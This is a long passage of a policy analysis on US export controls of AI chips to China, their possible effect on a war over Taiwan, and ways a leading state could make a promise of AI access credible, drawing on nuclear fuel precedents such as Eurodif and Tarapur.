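Two countries with equally good models may get very different amounts of work from them, because running each copy takes chips. Bresnick reports that Huawei will produce about 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026. Together they will provide less than 1 per cent of the computing capacity of the chips its American competitors will produce. Other Chinese firms make AI chips, and Zhipu has trained a model entirely on domestic ones, but Bresnick still considers the shortage of chips the biggest threat to China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that no other country is close to the United States in building data centres or producing chips.

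| What China uses | What the United States could still cut off | What China would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from American models | Accounts that developers use for distillation | Chinese models, including those already trained on American answers |
| American chips in China | New sales, and some smuggling | Chips already installed |
| American chips rented abroad | Access to the machines, within days | Models and data copied out in time |
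| Chinese-made chips | Foreign chipmaking equipment, spare parts and design software | Existing factories, for as long as it could maintain them |

Losing the rented computing would hurt China fastest. A Chinese laboratory halfway through training a model in Malaysia, for example, might lose months of work if it could not move the job to China. A ban on new chip sales would hurt more slowly, because installed chips keep working for years, unlike the oil that Japan's navy was using up in 1941. China's existing computing power would stay roughly the same for some time after a cut-off, and Chinese factories would add to it. China's computing power would decline only relative to that of the United States, and Chinese leaders would have time to see how quickly the gap was growing.

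Slow damage would give China more reason to hedge than to go to war, but that may not reassure its armed forces. Bresnick cites a Georgetown University study of thousands of Chinese military purchasing documents, in which the armed forces ask for AI to control drones, combine sensor data, help commanders make decisions and perhaps track American submarines. DeepSeek's models appear repeatedly in the documents. Some of these uses need large numbers of advanced chips, while others, such as recognising objects in images, can run on ordinary ones. A cut-off would therefore weaken the armed forces mostly in planning and analysis, where they hope AI will make up for inexperienced officers.

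This military use also gives the United States a reason to end the sales, however China behaves as a customer. The more the Chinese military relied on American chips, the more it would lose in a cut-off, and the harder it would be for an American president to justify continuing the sales.

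## Would supplying China with chips make a war over Taiwan less likely?

Nvidia designs its AI chips in the United States, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of them in Taiwan. China claims Taiwan, a self-governing democracy, as its own territory. If China relied on these chips, it would lose a supplier by attacking the island. Some analysts therefore think American export controls have removed one of China's reasons to keep the peace. Others think selling China the chips would make it strong enough to attack.

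### What does Copeland advise?

Copeland's *A World Safe for Commerce* (2024) applies his theory to the United States and China. According to Air University Press's review of the book, he builds four scenarios from two questions: whether China's economy will outgrow America's, and whether China's leaders will be rational and mainly want security. The worst case is a richer China whose leaders want something else, such as glory. He does not predict which scenario will come true.

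The Independent Institute's review lists his advice to American policymakers. They should avoid worsening the trade prospects of a rival in economic decline, because it may respond violently. They should not assume that China's Belt and Road programme of foreign loans and construction is aggressive, since all great powers try to expand their trade. They should also recognise that Chinese behaviour that looks like a quest for glory may be an attempt to stop a decline at home.

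In an interview for Bloomberg's *How a Trade War With China Could Become a Hot War* (2025), Copeland called an attack on Taiwan very unlikely. He said China's exports and imports equal 38 per cent of its GDP, and the Communist Party needs the growth they bring to keep the country stable. He cited a Bloomberg estimate that a complete break in trade would shrink the Chinese economy by 15 to 17 per cent. In his view, war would become likely only if Chinese leaders concluded that they were losing their trade and could not recover it through diplomacy. He compared China to Japan in 1941 and to the American colonies before 1776, whose growth Britain tried to restrict.

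The loss in the Bloomberg estimate could be a reason for peace or for war, depending on whether the sanctions come after an invasion or before one. If China's economy is 100 today and invading Taiwan would bring sanctions that cut it to 83, an invasion would cost China 17. If the United States had already imposed those sanctions, China would be at 83 without invading, and the threat of them could no longer deter it. This is why Copeland worries about Americans who treat an invasion as inevitable. In a 2024 episode of The Jacob Shapiro Podcast, *How to Avoid a U.S.-China War*, he argued that they are helping to bring one about.

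But Copeland supports continued restrictions on the most advanced technology. He thinks the restrictions have made China try slightly harder to become self-sufficient but have slowed its progress. This is hard to reconcile with his other views. In the same interview he said that a product's importance can far exceed its price, just as a car cannot run without petrol even though petrol is a tiny part of its weight. In his book he blames much of the hostility of the early 1960s on American presidents who refused to let the Soviet Union buy advanced technology. If advanced chips are like petrol, withholding them could alarm China even if other trade continued. His position makes sense only if the military danger of selling the chips outweighs the alarm caused by withholding them.

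### How could chips protect Taiwan?

Taiwan's leaders sometimes describe other countries' dependence on its chips as a "silicon shield" that deters invasion, according to Defense Priorities, an American think tank. The Stimson Center's *Semiconductors and Taiwan's "Silicon Shield"* reported in 2022 that TSMC supplied 70 per cent of the chips used by China's consumer electronics industry. TSMC also made 92 per cent of the most advanced chips designed by American companies.

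Ben Thompson, a technology analyst who has lived in Taipei on and off for two decades, has warned since 2020 that cutting China off from TSMC would weaken this protection. In his fullest argument, Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (2025), he reasons that China has a powerful incentive to leave Taiwan alone as long as it needs TSMC. Because of the controls, Chinese companies have learned to manage with chips from SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, while the American AI industry still depends completely on Taiwan. He concludes that a war that destroyed TSMC would hurt the United States more than China.

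In *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), which takes no position on the controls, describes two ways they could reduce what China would lose in a war over Taiwan. Chinese companies that cannot buy TSMC's chips lose nothing if a war stops production, and the controls also encourage China to build its own advanced factories. The United States could reverse the first effect by allowing sales again, but once China had good factories of its own, it might never depend on Taiwan again.

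The controls have removed only part of China's dependence, however, because they mainly cover the most advanced AI chips, the equipment to make them and certain companies. Copeland estimated in 2025, nearly three years after the main controls began, that China still imported 70 to 75 per cent of its high-tech chips, mostly from Taiwan, Japan and South Korea. If 2 of the 17 points China would lose by invading came from chips that the controls now block, the controls would have reduced that loss to 15 points, which matters but probably would not decide whether China invades.

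Thompson wants the United States to let China buy Nvidia's best chips and let Huawei and other Chinese companies have their own designs made at TSMC. To keep SMIC from replacing TSMC, he would tighten the ban on selling chipmaking equipment to China. He admits that he finds some of his proposals distasteful or even dangerous.

Trade expectations theory suggests a problem with this plan, which would make China more dependent without making its supply more secure. The equipment ban would also show Beijing that the United States wanted to keep China dependent. Chinese leaders would have good reason to expect Washington to use that dependence against them later. They had already reacted angrily when Howard Lutnick spoke of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

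China would also have to rely on Taiwan's government, which it does not recognise. The Diplomat (2025) reports that in June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to a list of foreign organisations that its companies may supply only with a government licence. Even if an American president allowed TSMC to supply Huawei again, TSMC would still need a licence from Taiwan's government.

### Would China fight sooner or later?

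The economics writer Noah Smith opposes the sales because he thinks America's technological lead is what deters China. In an article republished by Asia Times in January 2026, he argues that China can already manufacture far more than the United States, so the United States could win only a short, limited war, and only by using better technology. He says selling China chips would erode that advantage because missiles, drones and AI all depend on them.

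Smith cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much AI computing power the United States and China would each gain from chips made in 2026. With no exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much as China. If it sold Nvidia's H200 chip to China without restriction, it would gain only 1.2 to 6.7 times as much. The lowest figure assumes very high Chinese demand, but Beijing has held back purchases.

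Thompson and Smith both want China to keep postponing a war, but they disagree about how it would respond to an American lead in AI. Smith expects Chinese leaders to hesitate while they fear that American AI could defeat an attack. He hopes this would delay a war by five or ten years, during which Xi Jinping might lose power or China's ageing population might become unwilling to fight. Thompson thinks China has been waiting because its military and industrial position improves every year. If the United States developed military AI that China could not match, waiting would become dangerous for China. In Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* (2026), he argues that China's best strategy would then be to destroy TSMC, which it could do with missiles without invading.

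An example with invented numbers shows when each of them would be right. Suppose the Chinese government would fight over Taiwan only if it had more than a 40 per cent chance of winning. The table shows its chances today and in ten years under each American policy.

| China's position today | Chance of winning today | In ten years, with controls | In ten years, with chip sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly strong | 45% | 20% | 60% |
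| Weak | 30% | 15% | 50% |

If China is already fairly strong, export controls give it a reason to attack before its chances of winning fall, as Thompson fears, while chip sales let it wait. If China is weak, controls keep its chances too low for it to fight, as Smith hopes, while sales eventually make war attractive. China's chances today are the same under both policies because armed forces need years to turn chips into better weapons. Controls could therefore prevent a future attack but do little to prevent one that China is already strong enough to make. Sales would not be a permanent solution either, because China would end up strong enough to fight in both cases.

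In his analysis for Perry World House, Bresnick also describes controls as a delaying tactic and urges the Pentagon to use the time to protect American forces against AI-assisted Chinese surveillance. Such protection would help most if China were still weak. If China were already considering an attack, visible American preparations could give it another reason to hurry.

### Does China's policy depend on chips at all?

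China claimed Taiwan long before anyone restricted its access to chips. It also did not invade in the nearly four decades before TSMC was founded in 1987, so other obstacles must have been enough to stop it. According to China Books Review's *How to Avoid Conflict in Taiwan* (2024), Deng Xiaoping said in 1984 that China could wait 1,000 years for unification if necessary. His successors Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao presented war as a response to a Taiwanese declaration of independence. Under Xi, official propaganda has suggested that China might also use force to compel unification.

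The controls clearly did not create China's aim, but they may have affected how patiently China pursues it. Timing cannot show whether they did, because Xi was in power throughout the years when the United States tightened its restrictions. Even if a government's aim stays constant, when it acts depends partly on what it expects to lose. But if Taiwan declared independence, China might go to war no matter how many chips it was buying.

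Because Copeland assumes leaders mainly want security, his theory would poorly predict the behaviour of a leader who valued unification more than economic growth. Copeland thinks Vladimir Putin is driven by personal motives of this kind but that Xi is rational and cautious. He points out that China has kept postponing an invasion that people were predicting twenty years ago. Copeland's optimism about Taiwan therefore depends partly on his judgement of Xi's character.

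Opponents of the sales also say that China would try to replace foreign chips whatever the United States did. Copeland agrees that Xi made self-sufficiency a goal years before the main controls. Bresnick reports that China has told its chip factories to buy half their tools from domestic suppliers. The security analyst Dmitri Alperovitch, whom Smith quotes, expects China to use Nvidia's chips while it can get them and drop them as soon as its own are good enough. If he is right, sales would protect Taiwan only temporarily.

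That time could still be several years, because China cannot easily replace TSMC. According to ICLE, SMIC had planned to produce hundreds of thousands of wafers (the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips) a month with a process several generations behind TSMC's best, but the equipment controls held it to the low tens of thousands. Smith quotes a report that China has built a prototype of the machine it would need to make more advanced chips. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Chip sales could keep China dependent on Taiwan until then, but only if Beijing let its companies buy.

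Smith also argues that if the controls helped China's chip industry, Beijing would welcome them instead of demanding their removal. Beijing's complaints are good evidence that the controls hurt now, but weaker evidence about the long run, since controls that hurt at first can still leave China less dependent later.

### Three ways that controls could lead to war

People who say that chip controls endanger Taiwan may mean that China wants to seize Taiwan's chip factories, that China has less to lose if they are destroyed, or that China expects to fall further behind. These claims differ in their policy implications and in the evidence for them.

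Invading Taiwan to capture its chip factories would resemble Japan's seizure of the oil it could no longer buy, except that a chip factory is much harder to use after a war than an oilfield. In Stratechery's *Chips and China* (2022), Thompson argues that an invasion would destroy TSMC. An article in War on the Rocks adds that seizing TSMC would make sense only if the company could make advanced chips from Taiwanese supplies alone, but it depends on suppliers in other countries. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and it could refuse to service them.

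China might try to take control of TSMC without invading. The Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* describes a scenario in which Beijing puts pressure on traffic to and from Taiwan until TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion. A buyer with Chinese state credit then offers to purchase 51 per cent of the company, and Beijing promises to protect Taiwan's air and sea traffic if the sale goes through. The factories would survive, but China would still need foreign companies to keep supplying them. Wanting the factories is therefore a weak motive for war.

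The claim that China has less to lose is the liberal argument about opportunity cost, which Copeland accepts as part of his own theory. The argument is stronger if a war would destroy the factories, because China would then lose chips it could otherwise have bought. Its weakness is that advanced chips are only part of what China would lose in a war, along with most of its other trade and many lives.

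Trade expectations theory most strongly supports the claim about decline. In 2022 the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States needed to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" (Fortune 2022). In 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said of China, "No way are we going to let them catch up" (CSIS, *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*). A Chinese leader who believed them would expect the restrictions to last even if China behaved moderately. Copeland says that this kind of hopelessness pushed Japan to war. A leader driven by fear of decline would not need to capture TSMC, because destroying it would slow American AI.

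Chip sales would make war less likely for as long as they lasted if the danger is that China has too little to lose from a war. If the danger is instead that China expects lasting decline, sales would help only if Beijing believed they would continue and would let it keep up. An American president could allow sales in a day, but changing China's expectations would take longer.

### What could Chinese decisions reveal?

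Chinese behaviour would differ depending on which motive mattered most.

| If controls mainly make China | We would expect its government to |
|---|---|
| Want the factories | Plan to capture them undamaged, store the chemicals and spare parts they need, and train people to run them |
| Have less to lose | Take more risks over Taiwan as Chinese companies stop needing its chips, even while relations with Washington improve |
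| Expect lasting decline | Take more risks after new controls or advances in American AI, and fewer after concessions it believes, even if it buys no more from Taiwan |

The H200 episode comes close to separating the last two. American policy became friendlier when the United States allowed the sales in December 2025, but China bought so few of the chips that it had hardly any more to lose by attacking Taiwan than before. If China had then eased its military pressure on the island, this would have suggested that its expectations mattered more than its purchases. If the pressure had stayed the same, the result would be harder to interpret, because China's expectations might not matter or, as Bresnick believes, a temporary concession might not have changed them.

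Global Taiwan Institute's *How Taiwan's Chip Industry Navigates US Industrial Policy and Export Controls* (2025) suggests that Chinese companies may be stockpiling technology in case of future restrictions, but a country preparing for war would stockpile too. It would matter who ordered the purchases and why. A phone maker that stores a year's supply of the chips it uses is probably protecting its business, while a government order to store chips for missiles would be more worrying.

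Internal records would be better evidence than any of these decisions. If Chinese leaders discuss when to act on Taiwan without mentioning chips or American AI, neither export controls nor chip sales are likely to have much effect on the risk of war.

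## Can a promise of AI access be made hard to withdraw?

A lagging state will give little weight to a promise that the leader can break without losing anything. The leader could make its promise more believable by arranging to lose something if it withdraws access, or by giving up the means to withdraw it. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces this idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in the 1950s that states can tie their own hands to make breaking their word impossible or too damaging to themselves.

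Patell and Guest apply the idea to a different promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten its rivals' survival. Much of their analysis also fits a promise of access, which may be easier to secure. A leader would usually gain less by cutting off a customer than by dominating the world, so a penalty too small to deter domination might still deter a cut-off.

### Five ways to back a promise

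Patell and Guest take four kinds of cost from the political scientist Kai Quek. The costs differ in when the leader pays them and in whether the amount depends on what the leader does later.

| | The leader pays whatever it does later | The amount depends on whether it keeps its promise |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Sunk cost: it builds data centres for the lagging state at its own expense | Reducible cost: it gives a third party a deposit, which it recovers if access continues |
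| Later | Installment cost: it takes on the data centres' running costs for 20 years | Tying hands: it owes compensation if it withdraws access |

They also add foreclosure guarantees, which remove the option of breaking the promise. For example, a leader that delivered chips without a remote off switch could not disable them later.

Sunk costs can't prove that a leading state will keep its promise, because a state planning to cut off its rival would accept them too. Suppose an honest leading state would gain 10 from long-term trade in AI. A dishonest one would gain the same 10, plus another 30 by cutting off its rival once the rival depended on the trade. If the rival doesn't believe the promise, it will attack, and either kind of leading state would lose 40. Being believed is therefore worth 50 to the honest state and 80 to the dishonest one, so any sunk cost large enough to deter the dishonest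 state would also deter the honest one. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

Suppose the leader owes 35 only if it withdraws access. The schemer would get 10 by keeping its promise and 5 by breaking it (10 + 30 − 35), so it keeps the promise. The lagging state therefore does not have to work out which kind of leader it faces. In Patell and Guest's model, the penalty works if it is at least as large as the gain an aggressive leader expects from breaking its promise.

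Spending at the start can still help if it changes what the leader will want later. A data centre that could serve only customers in the lagging state would earn nothing after a cut-off, so its owners would have a reason to oppose one. The promise becomes more believable because of this future loss, not because of the money already spent.

The usual penalty for a broken promise is a damaged reputation, and Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. Other governments might be unable to punish a state that has a decisive strategic advantage, as Delaney also argued.

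### Why a penalty might stop working

A penalty has to bind the leader in the future, when the leader may be much stronger. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. If the leader's economy grew by 15 per cent a year, it would quadruple in ten years, and a fixed fine of $100 billion would be a quarter as large relative to the economy. The gain from a cut-off might also rise. If it went from 30 to 100 in the earlier example, the penalty of 35 would no longer deter the leader.

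The type-shift problem is that a government's aims may change. Voters may elect someone more hostile, or leaders may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. Let *q* be the chance that a well-meaning leader turns aggressive, *c* what the rival would lose by fighting now, and *V* what it would lose if the leader turned on it later. The rival keeps the peace only if

*q* ≤ *c*/*V*

If *c* is 20 and *V* is 100, *q* can be no more than 20 per cent. Suppose each American presidential election has a 10 per cent chance of bringing in an aggressive government. The chance that at least one has done so is 19 per cent after two elections and 27 per cent after three. The rival might therefore reject a promise meant to last twelve years even if it trusted the current president completely.

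Patell and Guest present this as a way for penalties to fail, but their own model seems to support a narrower conclusion. A penalty large enough to deter an aggressive leader would also deter one who became aggressive later. A change of government would defeat the penalty only if the new leaders wanted a cut-off more than the negotiators had allowed for, or if they could repeal it. The formula applies fully to promises backed only by goodwill.

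### Nuclear fuel as a precedent

Low-enriched uranium fuels most nuclear power stations, and only a few countries produce it. A plant that enriches uranium for electricity can also enrich it for bombs, so supplier states have tried to persuade others to buy fuel instead of making it. To do so, they have had to promise a reliable supply, as a leading AI state might promise reliable access to AI.

Iran tried to secure a supply of enriched uranium by buying a stake in the supplier. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* recounts that in 1974 the shah lent France's atomic energy commission $1 billion to build an enrichment plant. The plant belonged to Eurodif, a joint venture of France, Belgium, Italy, Spain and Iran. The loan entitled Iran to buy a tenth of the output, and in 1977 Iran paid another $180 million for future enrichment services. Eurodif never delivered any fuel to Iran.

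Iran was partly responsible for not getting the uranium. After the revolution of 1979, its new government had little interest in nuclear power, so it cancelled the agreement and stopped paying. The two countries then quarrelled for more than a decade over the loan and the cancelled orders. By 1991, Iran wanted the uranium again. That July, French newspapers reported that Iran's foreign minister had prevented the signing of a settlement by asking for the uranium at the last moment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*. France answered that the contract had expired in 1990. Under the settlement reached at the end of the year, Iran recovered $1.6 billion in principal and interest but got no uranium.

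Iran also kept an indirect stake of about 10 per cent in Eurodif. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) stated that the stake gave Iran no access to the technology and no right to take enriched uranium, and that France was blocking even the dividends because of United Nations (UN) sanctions. The stake did not secure supply because the plant stood in France and operated under French law alone. According to Arms Control Today, Iran treats the refusal as proof that foreign suppliers are unreliable and as a reason to make its own fuel. Iran's government had an interest in drawing that lesson because it already wanted an enrichment plant, and it tends to leave out that Iran cancelled first.

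India had a stronger legal claim. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel for the power station at Tarapur, near Bombay, for 30 years. India agreed to use no other enriched uranium there, which left it without a second supplier. In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive, and in 1978 Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act. The act required countries buying American fuel to open all their nuclear facilities to international inspection from September 1980, and India refused.

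The Indian foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, recounted this history to the lower house of parliament (Lok Sabha, *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement*, 1981). He argued that the agreement had the force of a treaty and that a later American law could not change it. India also had a personal assurance from President Carter, who announced in the Indian Parliament in January 1978 that the fuel would come. The prime minister told the Lok Sabha about this announcement that March (Lok Sabha, 1978).

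Carter did try to keep his word. In June 1980 he overruled the American nuclear regulator and approved two shipments of fuel to India. In his message to Congress, Carter (1980), *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India*, he justified the decision partly by the crisis in Iran and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, which had made good relations with India more valuable. In September the House of Representatives voted 298 to 98 to stop the fuel, but the Senate voted 48 to 46 to allow it. According to the Office of the Historian, only a majority in both chambers could block the sale. The shipments could therefore go ahead even though 70 per cent of the members who voted in the two chambers opposed them. If the law had required both chambers to approve the sale, the House vote would have blocked both shipments.

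The administration had to assure Congress that later shipments would meet the stricter rules. When India asked for a formal assurance of supply, American officials replied that the agreement made one unnecessary, but told India informally that more fuel would be hard to get. In April 1981 they said their laws left no hope of further supplies and suggested ending the agreement amicably. Only one of the two approved shipments had arrived by October 1982.

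By then Indian politicians had little faith in the guarantee. One member of parliament wanted fuel from several countries, and Rao promised to keep Tarapur running whatever the Americans decided. In a later debate, a member of the upper house called it "somewhat childish" to keep insisting on the agreement (Rajya Sabha, *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant*, 1982). Rao wanted to keep the agreement because some of its terms favoured India. He was considering an American proposal that France take over the supply on the same terms, and French fuel arrived in May 1983. If China lost access to American chips, it could not count on a similar replacement, because no other country could supply chips on the same scale.

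India's used fuel at Tarapur also gave the United States a reason to keep supplying it, because the fuel contained plutonium, which can be used in bombs. According to a press report that a member read to the Lok Sabha, the US deputy secretary of state, Warren Christopher, warned Congress that if the shipments stopped, India would probably consider itself free to extract the plutonium. The same risk shows why suppliers worry about what they have already delivered. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur* (1984), which argued the American case, complained that India claimed the right to use the plutonium for any purpose after 1993, including weapons.

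### A fuel bank that governments distrusted

A supplier could also hand over some fuel in advance to a neutral body. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) owns a reserve of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan. It completed the reserve in 2019 and says this is enough to fill one large reactor or to refuel it three times. NucNet, a nuclear news agency, reports that donors gave $150 million, which covers the estimated cost of operating the reserve for 20 years. Because the IAEA already holds the uranium, no supplier's legislature has to approve a new export before a country can use it.

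The guarantee is narrow, however. A country can draw on the bank only if exceptional circumstances have disrupted its supply and it cannot buy fuel elsewhere. The IAEA also requires it to have, and comply with, a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which the agency inspects all its nuclear material. The Tarapur cut-off happened because India refused such inspections, so the bank could not have helped. The bank therefore offers least to the countries that suppliers are most likely to cut off. Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA fuel bank begins operation* notes that the agency also needed transit agreements with China and Russia to get fuel to the bank.

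Many of the governments that the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank was meant to reassure distrusted it. In June 2009, developing countries on the IAEA's board stalled the plan because they thought it might endanger their right to make their own fuel (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Enthusiasm for Nuclear Fuel Bank Runs on Empty*, 2009). The IAEA said that using the bank would not affect that right, but Ta (2012) found that most people he spoke to at several seminars on the proposals sincerely believed recipients would have to give up enrichment.

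The suspicion had some basis, because the right was in dispute. Pandey (2026), in *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the ‘Inalienable Right to Nuclear Energy’ Dilemma?*, points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty neither grants nor forbids enrichment. An offer of AI access would raise the same suspicion if it left unclear whether the lagging state could keep developing its own chips and models. An explicit right to do so would reassure that state but also make it less dependent on the leader.

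Nuclear fuel is an easier case than AI in one respect, because uranium will run a reactor as well in ten years as it does today. A modest reserve can therefore replace a lost supplier for a while, whereas a reserve of AI models would soon be out of date.

### Treaties and automatic penalties

A treaty could require the leader to give notice, perhaps two years, before withdrawing access. The lagging state would have time to move its data, train its own models and negotiate. Notice would also make a sudden war less attractive, because the state would not lose access on the day it learned of the withdrawal. But if it could not build substitutes in two years, the end of the notice period would become a deadline for deciding whether to fight, much as Japan's shrinking oil stocks set one in 1941.

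The leading state would probably insist that a treaty include an exception for emergencies. The order of June 2026 that shut off two Anthropic models was a response to a supposed security emergency, so a treaty with a broad exception might not have prevented it. A treaty also gives limited protection against a legislature. In American courts a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty, and in the Tarapur case Congress in effect overrode a 30-year agreement halfway through its term. A law that requires a vote of both chambers to stop supplies would be harder to get round, because opponents of access would have to win in each chamber. The slowness that made the Jackson-Vanik amendment so hard to repeal would then help protect access.

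Patell and Guest describe a precedent for punishing a broken promise automatically. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, any participant could notify the UN Security Council that another was seriously failing to perform. UN sanctions would then return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. An AI treaty could work the same way. If the lagging state reported a cut-off, it would receive a deposit the leader had made, unless a panel found within 60 days that the leader had good cause.

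An automatic penalty needs a trigger that neither side can fake. Patell and Guest worry about this because they want to penalize surprise attacks, which an enemy might fake. Loss of access is easier to confirm, since users would notice at once if a model stopped answering. But the leading state could avoid the penalty by slowing the service or quietly supplying a weaker model. The treaty would therefore need regular tests of the service customers received, and both governments would have to accept the results.

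### Deposits and chips on foreign soil

A deposit with a third party, which Patell and Guest call an escrow, is the clearest example of a reducible cost. But if the leader gets the money back on a fixed date, it can break its promise the next day. The deposit also has to be large enough to matter but small enough for the leader's politicians to accept. And a leader with powerful AI might be able to take the deposit back by force, although the holder could destroy it first.

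One suggested solution to the problem of the date is for the leader to deposit something it can keep using. The United States could install many of its own AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. For a promise of access, the deposit could be data centres in the lagging state that both countries use. If the leader cut its rival off from other services, it would lose its share of the computing power to the rival.

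Such a deposit would lose value unless the leader kept adding to it. If the chips lost half their value every two years, $20 billion of chips would be worth $2.5 billion after six. The leader's economy would be growing meanwhile, so the penalty would shrink relative to it, as in the power-shift problem. The agreement could require the leader to replace a share of the chips each year, but a leader preparing a cut-off might stop. The missed replacements would warn the lagging state that something was wrong, and it would then have to decide how to respond while the remaining deposit was still worth something.

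### Off switches and location checks

A leading state would be more willing to export chips if it could check where they were or turn them off. A trusted server can test a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres from the server. This test can show that a buyer has not sent its chips to a distant country, but not whether a hospital or a missile laboratory in the same city is using them.

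A remote off switch would let the leader withdraw access, though location checks alone would not. If chips on the lagging state's soil had such a switch, they would be little safer from a cut-off than a rented service. They would also be useless as a deposit, because the leader could disable them before the lagging state seized them. The leader could share control, so that the chips shut down only if a neutral body also agreed, but the lagging state's engineers would still have to be confident that there was no second, hidden switch.

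Another possibility is to limit what the chips can do instead of how long they work. Patell and Guest discuss proposals for hardware that would enforce such limits, though it might take several years to develop. A chip might run finished models indefinitely but be unable to work with thousands of others to train a new one. The lagging state would keep the economic benefits after a quarrel, and the leader would have less reason to fear that its chips were helping a rival overtake it. However, finished models also have military uses, and the lagging state would still depend on someone else for better models.

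### Stockpiles and dependence in both directions

A lagging state could protect itself without any promise from the leader by buying more chips than it needed and keeping copies of every open-weight model. This stockpile would keep its hospitals and ministries running after a cut-off, but it would do much less for the country's relative power. A state that started with half the leader's computing power would have only a sixteenth as much as the leader after three years if the leader's doubled each year and its own stayed the same.

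The lagging state could also punish a cut-off by withholding something the leader needs, as China could with rare earths. This threat would not depend on either side trusting a court or a third party, or on American voters caring about a broken promise, because the lost supplies would hurt American factories directly. If the leader gained 30 from withdrawing AI access but lost 40 from the rare earths cut-off, it would keep its promise whatever it thought of its rival.

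The balance would last only until one side found a substitute. New mines might reduce the leader's loss from 40 to 15, and the leader would then gain by cutting off access. Powerful AI might speed up the search for substitutes by helping to design magnets that need no rare earths. Each government would watch the other's efforts to diversify. To the lagging state, a new American refinery could look like preparation for breaking the agreement, even if the Americans built it only to protect themselves. The two countries could publish the size of their stockpiles and agree to reduce their dependence at similar speeds, but neither has an obvious reason to stay vulnerable longer than it must.

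The leader also has an advantage in timing, because it could stop a hosted service in an hour, while an embargo on magnets would do little harm at first to factories with a few months' supply. Mutual dependence therefore works better with slower forms of access, such as yearly deliveries of chips, than with hosted models. It could also make a crisis more dangerous, because a dispute over one product could interrupt trade in both and leave each government with less to lose by fighting.

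Two further designs are at the extremes of what is possible. If the leader published the weights of its best model, it could never take back the copies, but it would also be giving them to every other state and criminal group. A jointly owned AI system that needed both governments' consent to operate would stop either from excluding the other, but would also let either shut it down.

### What the leader would give up

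The designs that best protect the lagging state from a cut-off also leave it with the most capability if relations turn hostile.

| Design | What the lagging state keeps after a cut-off | What the leader risks |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted models under a treaty | Time to prepare, if the leader honours the notice period | Little, since it can still stop the service |
| Chips with a shared off switch | The chips, unless the neutral body agrees to disable them | Military use that it cannot stop alone |
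| Chips limited to running finished models | Its present services, for as long as the chips last | Military use of those models, and the chance that engineers remove the limits |
| Unrestricted chips and copies of weights | The ability to run and improve the models | Much of its lead |

An example with invented numbers shows how a leader might choose what access to offer. Suppose that without an offer there is a 10 per cent chance of war, and that war would mean a loss of 200 for the leader, so its expected loss is 20. Making access more durable lowers the chance of war but also gives the rival more help.

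| Offer | Chance of war | Harm from helping the rival | Total expected loss if war costs 200 | Total expected loss if war costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Hosted models under a treaty | 8% | 1 | 17 | 81 |
| Limited chips on the rival's soil | 5% | 5 | 15 | 55 |
| Unrestricted chips and weights | 3% | 20 | 26 | 50 |

If the leader's losses from war would be 200, its best choice is to offer limited chips, and giving away everything is worse than making no offer. If its losses would be 1,000, the most generous offer is best. A leader that considers war very unlikely will therefore offer only access it can take back, even if that offer would not reassure its rival. The example also assumes that the extra capability does not make the rival more willing to fight later. If it does, as Noah Smith fears over Taiwan, the figures in the last row are too low.

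The leader could reduce the conflict between these aims by handing over durable access in small steps. It might promise to give the lagging state a copy of each leading model a year after its release. If the leader broke its promise, the lagging state would keep the copies it already had and lose only future models. The leader would keep a year's lead and could stop sharing models if its rival became aggressive. The yearly fuel shipments to Tarapur spread the risk in a similar way, except that India used up the fuel, while the lagging state would keep the models.

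A year's delay would matter most if progress were fast. If the ability of the best models doubled every four months, a year-old model would have an eighth of the leader's ability. The lagging state could then receive every model on time and still fear that the leader was about to become strong enough to threaten its survival.
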